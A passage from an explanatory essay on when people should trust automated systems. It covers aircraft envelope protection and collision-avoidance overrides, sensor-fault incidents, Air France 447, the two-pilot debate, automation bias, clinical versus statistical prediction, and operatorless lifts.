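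Boeing's 777 and 787 also have computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but their limits are soft, meaning that a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed them. If the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back. Close to a stall, the column becomes heavier to pull.

Airbus's approach works best when a pilot has to react instantly. If a mountain appears ahead, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling. On a Boeing, the pilot must judge, under great stress, how to pull hard enough to clear the mountain without stalling the wings. In 2009, an A320 landed on the Hudson River after losing both engines. American investigators found that the protection had let the captain pull fully back without risk of a stall, and that it had limited how far the nose rose just before the aircraft hit the water.

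Boeing's approach assumes that designers can't foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may sometimes choose to damage the aircraft rather than crash. The usual example is a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice what an Airbus would have allowed. They damaged the tail, but everyone survived. The example is imperfect. A gentler pull might have been enough, since the aircraft levelled out with more than 9,000 feet to spare, and a hard limit on bank might have kept it from rolling into the dive.

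Accident statistics can't settle the argument, because both manufacturers' aircraft crash very rarely and differ in many other ways, and hardly any accidents depend on whether a pilot could exceed a limit. Both companies let computers oppose the pilot, and they disagree only about who should have the final say if the pilot insists.

### What makes an override acceptable

In each of these cases people have only seconds to act, sometimes too few to understand what is happening. The machine has better information for the task, such as the other aircraft's altitude and intended manoeuvre, or the height of the ground in the dark. Nobody on board disputes the goal. The intervention is also narrow. TCAS controls only whether the aircraft climbs or descends, usually for less than a minute, and then the crew returns to the controller's instructions. Envelope protection is always active, but in ordinary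 flying a pilot never reaches its limits.

In 2006 Boeing received a patent for an "uninterruptible" autopilot that lacks most of these features. It was meant to defeat hijackers. The pilots, onboard sensors or a government agency on the ground could activate it, and it would then fly the aircraft to an airport and land. Nobody in the cockpit could switch it off. It might control the aircraft for hours, and would have to select an airport and determine whose instructions to follow. The crew and a government might disagree about whether there was a hijacking. There is no evidence that any airliner carries such a system. One of the main concerns is that a hacker could activate it and the pilots would be unable to take back control.

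### When the machine is wrong

The same objection applies, less drastically, to every machine that can overrule a person. Its authority is useful only because people cannot easily cancel it, which makes it dangerous when its information is false. On the 737 MAX, a system that pilots did not know about repeatedly acted on data from one faulty sensor.

Hard limits have failed in a similar way. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units sent bursts of false angle-of-attack readings. The flight control computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first this had no effect. At least 110 passengers were hurt. Airbus changed the software. Australian investigators knew of no similar event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340.

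In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew had a way to stop the computers, but it was not obvious. They held the stick back to keep the aircraft level, and after discussing the problem with engineers on the ground, they switched off an air data unit so that the computers would drop the protection that was lowering the nose.

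Designers' main reply is to limit what a machine can do when it is wrong. A needless TCAS advisory usually causes only a climb or descent of a few hundred feet, or an abandoned landing. Boeing's redesign of the MAX system took the same approach. Auto GCAS switches itself off if it detects unreliable sensor data. Airbus's computers similarly drop some of their protections when they detect that the data disagree, although the crew then loses that help just when the instruments have become confusing.

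Another reply is to give the pilot an override, as on the F-16, but this only works if pilots use it at the right times. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) quotes Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who asked whether pilots should have this power and warned, "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." That risk could make people too reluctant to intervene. The TCAS figures, however, show that crews often disregarded an instruction that was supposed to outrank their own judgement. Designers therefore have to allow for people overriding the machine too rarely as well as too often, and which is worse depends on the task. A pilot who wrongly cancels Auto GCAS will probably hit the ground within seconds, while the Lufthansa crew had time to work out that the computers were wrong.

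## Why do airliners still have two pilots?

Early airliners crossing an ocean often carried five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better equipment replaced the last three, one after another. The autopilot now steers for most of nearly every flight, but European rules still require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

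### What the crew adds

Pilots set the autopilot's targets and change them when circumstances change, such as when a passenger falls ill. Software can do some of this. Garmin's emergency autoland picks an airport by itself, but only to land an aircraft when nobody on board can fly it.

Pilots also deal with combinations of faults that no designer planned for. On November 4, 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 burst minutes after take-off from Singapore, and the fragments cut wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines. The aircraft's computers displayed dozens of fault messages, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures. They decided not to follow those that called for moving fuel between tanks, because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. They landed safely with all 469 people on board. Three extra pilots were in the cockpit, so the example is better evidence for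 having skilled people on board than for having exactly two.

Autopilots are poorly suited to such events because they can do only what their rules cover. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, classes them with systems that follow if-then rules written by people. Such systems often improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new situations.

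The second pilot is also the fallback for the first. Aviation doctors use a rough calculation called the 1% rule. If a pilot has a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year, the chance in any one hour is 0.01/8,760, or about one in a million. About a tenth of flying time is critical enough for this to be immediately dangerous, and the calculation assumes that the other pilot fails to take over safely one time in 100. The chance of a fatal accident from this cause, per flight hour, is then

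1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

This risk of about one in a billion per hour equals the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. All three inputs are round numbers, as they were in the calculation for Concorde. The last two depend on the second pilot, who has time to take over during the less critical nine-tenths of the flight. Without a second pilot or a machine that can take over, the risk rises to about one in a million per hour, 1,000 times higher.

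### The ironies of automation

It is harder to measure how well pilots serve as the fallback for the autopilot. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that the fallback role gets harder as automation improves. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible, which leaves operators to watch the machine and do whatever was too difficult to automate.

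People are bad at keeping watch when very little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not do so effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the human watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, as happened when Turkish Airlines 1951 lost speed.

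Taking over after a long period of watching is also difficult. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect repeatedly and make the process swing back and forth. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what is happening, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build one.

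When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the task calls for more skill than normal. Simulator practice helps, but it can't include faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

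### Missed warnings and rusty skills

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events. The aid also sometimes recommended a wrong action, and students followed about 65% of these recommendations even though their training and fully reliable gauges contradicted them. Both kinds of error are examples of automation bias.

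These results do not mean that people are better off without an aid. Suppose an aid misses one event in 100, and people always respond correctly when it alerts them:

| Arrangement | Events missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Person alone, missing 3% | 300 |
| Aid, with a person who watches as carefully as if alone | 3 |
| Aid, with a person who misses 41% of what the aid misses | 41 |

The aid still prevents most of the misses, but a designer who multiplied the two separate failure rates would expect only three. The true figure would be about 14 times higher, because people are less watchful when they have the aid. The calculation leaves out wrong recommendations, which would make the aid look worse. Students may also behave differently from pilots, although Mosier and colleagues had found both kinds of error among professional pilots in a simulator a year earlier.

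The evidence on flying skills is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse.

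A larger study did find a loss of manual skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, which supports Bainbridge's point that a skilled operator can become unskilled.

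### Air France 447

On the night of June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. In the previous 30 days, the three pilots had logged 157 hours and six landings between them. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened.

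An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and one of the displayed speeds fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the measurements no longer agreed, the autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight control computers also turned off the protection that normally prevents an Airbus from stalling.

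| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot on the right takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
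| About 1 minute | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The speed displays were wrong for only about a minute. The procedure was to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust, which would have kept the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. Instead, the copilot moved the stick almost fully from side to side, and the aircraft rolled back and forth much as Bainbridge had described. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed.

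The aircraft left the limits of normal flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it.

The equipment made the problem harder to understand. No message indicated that the measured speeds disagreed. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, and it sometimes showed a command to raise the nose. By design, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. Lowering the nose during the fall could therefore bring the warning back. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

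The BEA thought some of these problems extended beyond this crew. The copilots had never practised manual flying or this procedure at high altitude. In 17 similar events the BEA examined, crews had rarely used the procedure and many had not believed the stall warning. Those crews kept control, which had helped persuade the airline, Airbus and the authorities that the procedure was enough protection. As with the 737 MAX, the safety analysis had classed the failure as "major" on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond correctly. The BEA concluded that the planned safeguards all depend on the crew, so they fail together when a surprised crew loses control of the aircraft and no longer understands the situation.

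The accident can support an argument for removing pilots as well as one for keeping them. The aircraft carried three qualified pilots, and they did not prevent the accident. A computer could have held the nose angle and thrust for a minute, probably better than the two startled pilots did. But designers can program that response only for a failure they have foreseen.

### One pilot flying and one asleep

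Long flights often carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps, so that airlines would need fewer pilots. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough to allow this for long periods, if new systems, procedures and training support it. They also see it as a possible step towards flying the whole route with one pilot.

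EASA commissioned a study of whether letting one pilot rest while the other flies alone could be as safe as today's two-pilot operation. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results, drawing on interviews, a survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. In the version the researchers tested, the second pilot could leave the cockpit only if the autopilot was engaged, there were no serious faults and no bad weather was expected. The pilots briefed each other before and after the rest period, which could last up to 150 minutes. After waking, the resting pilot had to wait 15 minutes before touching the controls or helping with decisions.

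The waiting period after a rest exists because of sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. Air France 447 fell into the sea in less than five minutes. The simulator experiments found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as otherwise. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Many pilots also found it hard to observe the waiting period, especially when the captain was waiting.

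A pilot flying alone also has no colleague to catch mistakes. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error was discovered only after the other pilot returned. A colleague can also notice odd behaviour or sweating and ask what is wrong. One simulation suggested that this takes about 90 seconds on average, and Rutten and colleagues judged existing sensors less accurate than a colleague and often slower. A lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in throughout, although healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

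The study concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the planned systems, so nobody could estimate how well they would work. The study did not prove that flying with one pilot in cruise would be more dangerous, but aviation regulators expect anyone proposing a change to show that it is safe.

In response, EASA turned its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" for two pilots, with equipment that reduces their workload and monitors their alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if that technology proves its benefit in normal service. Airbus is expected to continue its own research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). EASA has kept working on automation, and in September 2026 it was moving towards specific requirements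 for AI in aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) argues that the purpose of smaller crews is to stretch the limits on working hours by giving pilots longer rests in flight. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to relax those limits, and expected no economic benefit unless they did. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2*. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft. For today's cockpits, the European study supports the unions' position.

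Some small jets do fly with one pilot, but in September 2026 the American regulator, the FAA, withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed this in about 1,250 Cessna Citation business jets (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow the flights, including approving a modification to the aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

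### Would passengers board without a crew?

Bainbridge expected people to remain in some automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Surveys give this some support, but the answers depend on the question. When the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17% said they were likely to. Two years later the software company Ansys surveyed about 22,000 people, and 70% said they would be ready to fly in an autonomous aircraft within their lifetime. Agreeing to fly someday is a much weaker commitment than buying a ticket. Both surveys are several years old, and nobody could yet buy a ticket for a pilotless airliner, so they measured what people imagined they would do.

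Passengers and regulators trust an airliner's autopilot within stated operating limits and with a trained crew who can correct it. So far, they have not had to trust it alone. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) describe a person who supervises a machine while it acts independently as "on the loop", which is the position of airline pilots during cruise.

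Airliners' low accident rate comes from flights with both an autopilot and pilots, so it cannot show how safe the same autopilot would be with nobody there to take over. A manufacturer that wanted to remove the crew would need new evidence. It would also need a different autopilot, because today's autopilots hand control to the pilots when their data stop making sense.

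## Which properties of these domains justify relying on the machine?

Autopilots are the accepted default even though they still need a crew as a fallback. Seven properties of the task could justify that:

1. People fix the goal beforehand, and nobody disputes it.
2. Success is measurable and soon known.
3. The environment follows stable laws that engineers can model well.
4. Engineers can state the operating limits, and users can check them.
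5. The system detects failures, and a fallback exists.
6. The people who use the machine and the people who bear its risks want the same outcome.
7. Independent bodies investigate failures and can ground the system.

Aviation has most of these properties at once, so its record alone can't show which of them matter. Clinical prediction and automatic lifts help to separate them. Psychologists have compared simple formulas with clinicians on predictions that both often get wrong, and lifts have carried passengers without a trained operator for decades.

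### Who sets the goal

Most people let a map app choose the route, but fewer would let a car choose the destination, as Conn (2017) observed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that the person controlling a walking robot is content to let the machine decide where each foot lands, as long as its steps don't conflict with a higher-level command.

Engineers can measure a machine's errors when its goal is fixed. When an autopilot holds a heading of 090, its error is the number of degrees it is off that heading. But if a captain has to choose between the nearest airport and one near a better hospital, the autopilot has no error to reduce until the captain chooses. Greene worries about more flexible machines because open-ended tasks come with unstated limits. A manager who asks an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not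 break the law or spend all the company's money on it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to describe how much of a task a machine takes over. It divides the task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and designers can automate each of these to a different degree. Its scale for choosing an action has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

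The systems below all gather and analyse information automatically, but they differ in what happens next.

| System | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car navigation | Driver | Software proposes a route | Driver |
| Autopilot holding a heading | Crew | Autopilot | Autopilot |
| TCAS, for avoiding other aircraft | Designers and regulators | TCAS | Pilot, or the autopilot on some aircraft |
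| Auto GCAS, for avoiding the ground | Designers and the air force | Auto GCAS | Auto GCAS, unless the pilot overrides it |

People set the goal in every row, even where a machine can override the pilot. The model has no separate function for setting the goal, so designers can use it to decide how far to automate a task only after someone has set the task's goal.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider first how automation would affect the person's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable it was and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The scale is more useful for describing designs than for predicting behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agreed with a colleague's criticism that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

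Even a precise goal can serve some people at the expense of others. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a residential street to save them two minutes. The drivers get what they wanted, but the residents get the traffic and had no say. Airline pilots are on board, so they share the passengers' interest in where the plane lands. Manufacturers and airlines share that interest less fully, because they also benefit from spending less on training or equipment. When the people who choose a machine don't bear its risks, its accuracy is a weaker reason for everyone else to accept it.

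### Feedback and regularity

Psychologists have long studied the similar problem of when to trust the intuition of experienced people. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often judge well in seconds. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed, concluding that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a book chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

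A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a fire commander can learn to recognise it. A stock trader has no comparable sign to learn, because other traders would already have acted on any public information that reliably predicted a share's price, and the price would have moved. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, highly educated experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers.

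Stable laws therefore help people as well as machines, so they do not automatically favour the machine. Kahneman and Klein thought algorithms clearly outperform people in two settings. In very regular ones, such as the automatic trains at airports, both can perform almost perfectly, but people's attention occasionally lapses. In very irregular ones, the useful cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently. Between these extremes, a nurse who has seen many sick infants may notice an infection before the blood test does. Holding an altitude for nine hours is a very regular task during which a pilot's attention can lapse, which largely explains why the autopilot does it better.

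Because physical laws are stable, engineers can also test a system against conditions it has not yet met. A simulated landing in a strong crosswind is informative because air will behave the same way next year. This advantage disappears when there is an opponent, since a spoofer can study how receivers detect false signals and change the signals to avoid detection.

Because success is measurable, engineers can find out whether the machine works. After an automatic landing, they know within seconds how far along the runway the wheels touched down. But feedback helps only if people use it. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident in individual cases.

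Feedback can also mislead. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease. He was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next, so his perfect record was evidence that he was spreading typhoid rather than detecting it.

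Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. They compare the setting in which someone learns with the one in which that person later uses the lesson. Suppose a company hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. It never finds out how those with lower scores would have performed, so it cannot judge whether the cut-off is sensible. If the local university then lowers its standards, new applicants may also differ from those on whom the company based its judgement, and more data from the same source will not correct either problem.

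The distinction also applies to machines, if tests before certification count as the learning setting and airline service as the setting of use. Boeing's simulator test for the 737 MAX did not resemble the failures that crews later faced, so Boeing drew the wrong conclusion from it about how fast pilots would respond.

Operating limits help keep those two settings alike. If a manufacturer has demonstrated automatic landings in crosswinds of up to 25 knots, a crew can check the reported wind and decline to use the system at 30 knots. Such a limit works only if somebody can tell when conditions are outside it. A driver's navigation unit is implicitly limited to roads that match its map, but neither the driver nor the software can check this before the trip.

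### Faults and investigations

Some faults will occur even within the limits. A fallback can turn them into delays, and it lets designers accept a less reliable machine. Regulators therefore tolerate more frequent failures in an automatic landing system that hands over to a pilot than in one that must finish the landing itself. If a fault isn't detected in time, the fallback may start too late or not at all, as on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. A fallback also helps little if the same fault disables it or if the person who must take over is out of practice.

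Serious failures are too rare for one airline to learn from its own, so it helps that independent investigators' findings reach every operator. The regulator's power to ground an aircraft also gives the manufacturer a reason to fix it quickly. That power does not prevent a first accident, and it did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash. But where nobody has a comparable power, a known fault can persist for years, as the family in the North Carolina bridge lawsuit alleged happened with Google's map.

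### Preferring a machine that is often wrong

Research on medical and psychological predictions provides strong evidence that a machine doesn't have to be nearly perfect before people should prefer it, although aviation's standards can suggest otherwise. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a patient would become violent. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

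Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), later combined 136 such studies on human health and behaviour, and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein give the count:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula better | 63 | 46% |
| No difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician better | 8 | 6% |

The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of psychiatric hospital stays. They still made many mistakes, but fewer than the clinicians.

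Much of the advantage comes from consistency. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician. All the medical knowledge in the equation came from the clinician, but the equation always gave the same answer for the same scores.

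A simple model shows how much inconsistency can cost. Suppose a clinician's ratings follow a sensible rule plus random variation. Then

accuracy of clinician = accuracy of rule × √(consistency)

where accuracy is the correlation with the true outcome, and consistency is the correlation between two ratings of the same cases by the same clinician. If the rule has an accuracy of 0.5 and the consistency is 0.64, the clinician's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Applying the rule mechanically would restore the lost tenth.

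A common objection is that a formula ignores unusual facts. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should expect him to stay at home. Overruling the formula is right in such cases, but people have to be able to recognise them. Suppose a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, and a clinician overrules it 100 times. In 20 of those cases, the clinician has spotted a real exception and corrects a mistake. The other 80 are ordinary cases, and the formula was right in about 56 of them. In total, the clinician corrects about 44 predictions and spoils about 56, which leaves about 688 right. If the clinician had overruled the formula only in the 20 real exceptions, 720 would have been right.

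Another objection is that a formula cannot observe a patient as a trained person can. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares ways of combining information, which may include an interviewer's ratings. A hospital can therefore have a nurse judge how agitated a patient is and use a formula to weigh that judgement with the other information.

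Kahneman and Klein had more serious reservations. They did not think the studies showed that clinicians are incompetent, since the tasks were mostly ones in which nobody could predict well, and the studies had not caught clinicians missing strong cues that the formulas used. They also listed demanding conditions for building such a formula:

- confidence that it uses an adequate list of variables;
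- an outcome that people can measure reliably;
- a body of similar cases;
- benefits large enough to justify the cost;
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete.

They thought people should keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, because conditions change. Researchers can compare a formula with a clinician only where somebody has recorded a measurable outcome, so the 136 studies provide little evidence about decisions with no agreed measure of success.

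Kahneman and Klein's example of a good replacement is personal loan approval, where algorithms have made decisions faster, cheaper and, in their view, fairer. But like the company that hires by test score, the lender sees results only for the applicants it accepts. It never learns whether those it rejected would have repaid. The formula may still be better than a loan officer, who lacks the same information, but its record will look more complete than it is.

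How reliable a machine must be depends on the alternatives. Suppose that in dense fog a pilot landing by hand would crash once in 100 attempts, an automatic system once in 10,000, and a crew that diverts to a clear airport once in ten million. The automatic system is 100 times safer than the pilot, but the crew should still divert, because that is 1,000 times safer again. A psychiatrist deciding whether to discharge a patient has no comparably safe option, because keeping the patient in hospital can also do harm. A formula that is wrong 30% of the time may therefore be the best guide available.

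A machine must therefore be nearly perfect where the stakes are high and people have a safe way to avoid the task, but in general it can be preferable without being nearly perfect. The formulas also succeed without well-modelled laws or quick feedback. They do need an agreed, measurable outcome, because without one nobody could say that the formula was better. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern accuracy and cost, and none covers who is harmed by the errors or who can stop the system. These questions matter when an accurate formula will make decisions about people who did not choose it.

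### Lifts without operators

Trained operators once drove lifts by hand, opening the doors and trying to stop level with each floor. *The Evolution of Elevators*, an engineering article, describes the lift's job as moving people and cargo safely and quickly between altitudes. The passenger chooses the floor, and anyone can see at once whether the car has reached it. The car runs on rails in a closed shaft, a much more regular environment than the sky.

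The goal involves some conflict, but this is a smaller obstacle to relying on the machine when little is at stake. In *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the lift historian Lee Gray describes the "collective control" that engineers at the manufacturer Otis completed in 1925. Earlier automatic lifts answered one call at a time, but this system stored several and picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. Such a system determines who waits. Stopping at the fifth and third floors saves those passengers time but delays a passenger coming down from the eighth. This doesn't require a debate about fairness, because the delayed passenger loses only a few seconds.

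Removing the operator also left undone some jobs that nobody had assigned to the machine, such as turning people away from a full car. Passengers on their own often crowded in, and designers could not rely on them to respect the load limit. The American safety code of 1955 therefore required passenger lifts to cope with a 25% overload, according to *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, a history by ASME, the engineering society that publishes the code.

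Lifts differ most from airliners in what can be done after a fault. A lift that detects a fault can usually stop while its passengers wait for a mechanic, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs someone on board who can keep flying it. This difference explains better than the quality of the automation why lifts lost their operators while airliners kept two pilots.

Stopping a lift is safe only if its doors are safe too. Interlocks prevent a lift from moving while a door is open. Engineers helping to prepare an early American safety code estimated that good interlocks could prevent 73.8% of fatal accidents. But they can fail through human error. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, described a lift that could move with its doors open because somebody had reconnected a wire to the wrong terminal, which bypassed the interlocks.

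Outside supervision grew along with the machines. ASME's *Heavy Lifting* reports that the society's first lift code, from 1921, had 25 pages and that today's has more than 350. New York City's chief lift inspectors have long sat on the committee that writes the code.

The interests of the people involved match less well, because passengers get the convenience and building owners save operators' wages, while mechanics and builders bear much of the risk. Lifts and escalators in the United States killed about 30 people a year, according to *Deaths and injuries involving elevators or escalators (superseded)* (2006). Lifts accounted for almost 90% of the deaths, and 14 of the victims each year worked on or near lifts. The number of construction workers killed in lift-related accidents rose from 14 in 2003 to 28 in 2016, according to *Elevator related construction fatalities on the rise*, an article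 in the workplace safety magazine ISHN. Operators would not have prevented most of these workers' deaths, so the deaths are not a reason to bring operators back, but a safety record that counts only passengers omits them.

Lifts have an excellent safety record for passengers. Americans make about 20.6 billion lift trips a year, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. Excluding workers, about 13 people die a year, or roughly one per 1.6 billion trips, though the figures come from different years. By the rule of three, it takes three billion trips without a failure to show that the failure occurs less than once in a billion trips. American lifts make that many trips in about eight weeks. Because lifts differ in design, this total doesn't test any single system, but very rare dangers can still be found through use much sooner in lifts than in aircraft.

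### What only made people comfortable

Building owners did not have that record when they began to remove operators. Henn (2015) tells the popular version in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. Driverless lifts appeared around 1900, but people walked out when they saw no operator. In 1945 a strike by New York's operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, and owners demanded a change. Manufacturers then won passengers over with a recorded voice, a large red stop button, and advertisements showing children and grandmothers riding alone. By Henn's account, public acceptance took more than 50 years.

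Gray's technical history suggests that fear was only part of the reason for the delay. Passengers on the first automatic lifts had to open and close the doors themselves, and the car could stop level with the floor only if it moved slowly, so operators were still useful in busy buildings. Owners had a reason to replace them, since one estimate from 1927 put the wages for running two lifts around the clock at about $4,000 a year. Operators wanted to keep their jobs, and in 1953 a union representing 4,000 of them in Chicago campaigned against automatic lifts, according to a newspaper report kept by Pessimists Archive.

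One way to tell whether a feature justified relying on automatic lifts or only reassured passengers is to ask whether removing it would change the number of accidents. Removing the door interlocks certainly would, but removing the recorded voice would probably make little difference, although it did tell people to stand clear of the doors. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 magazine report that called Westinghouse's new "Phantom Voice" a temporary aid to acceptance. According to the report, owners would keep operators on lifts that did not need them until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". The stop button calmed people and could also halt the car. In Henn's account, the recorded voice told passengers to use the phone in a real emergency, which gave them a fallback as well as reassurance.

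People can remain uncomfortable with a machine long after the evidence shows that it is reliable. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) reports that New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 by November 1963, but some passengers still refused to board an empty car. They waited until half a dozen people were inside, although those people could not have driven or repaired the lift. Drivers can also feel comfortable without enough evidence, for example when they follow a satellite route at night with no assurance that the map is correct.

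## Why does a good record not settle a morally loaded decision?

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, require bail first, or keep the defendant in jail. Many judges receive a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A lawyer defending Wisconsin's use of such scores wrote that evidence has "a better track record for assessing risks and needs than intuition alone", according to Prison Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*.

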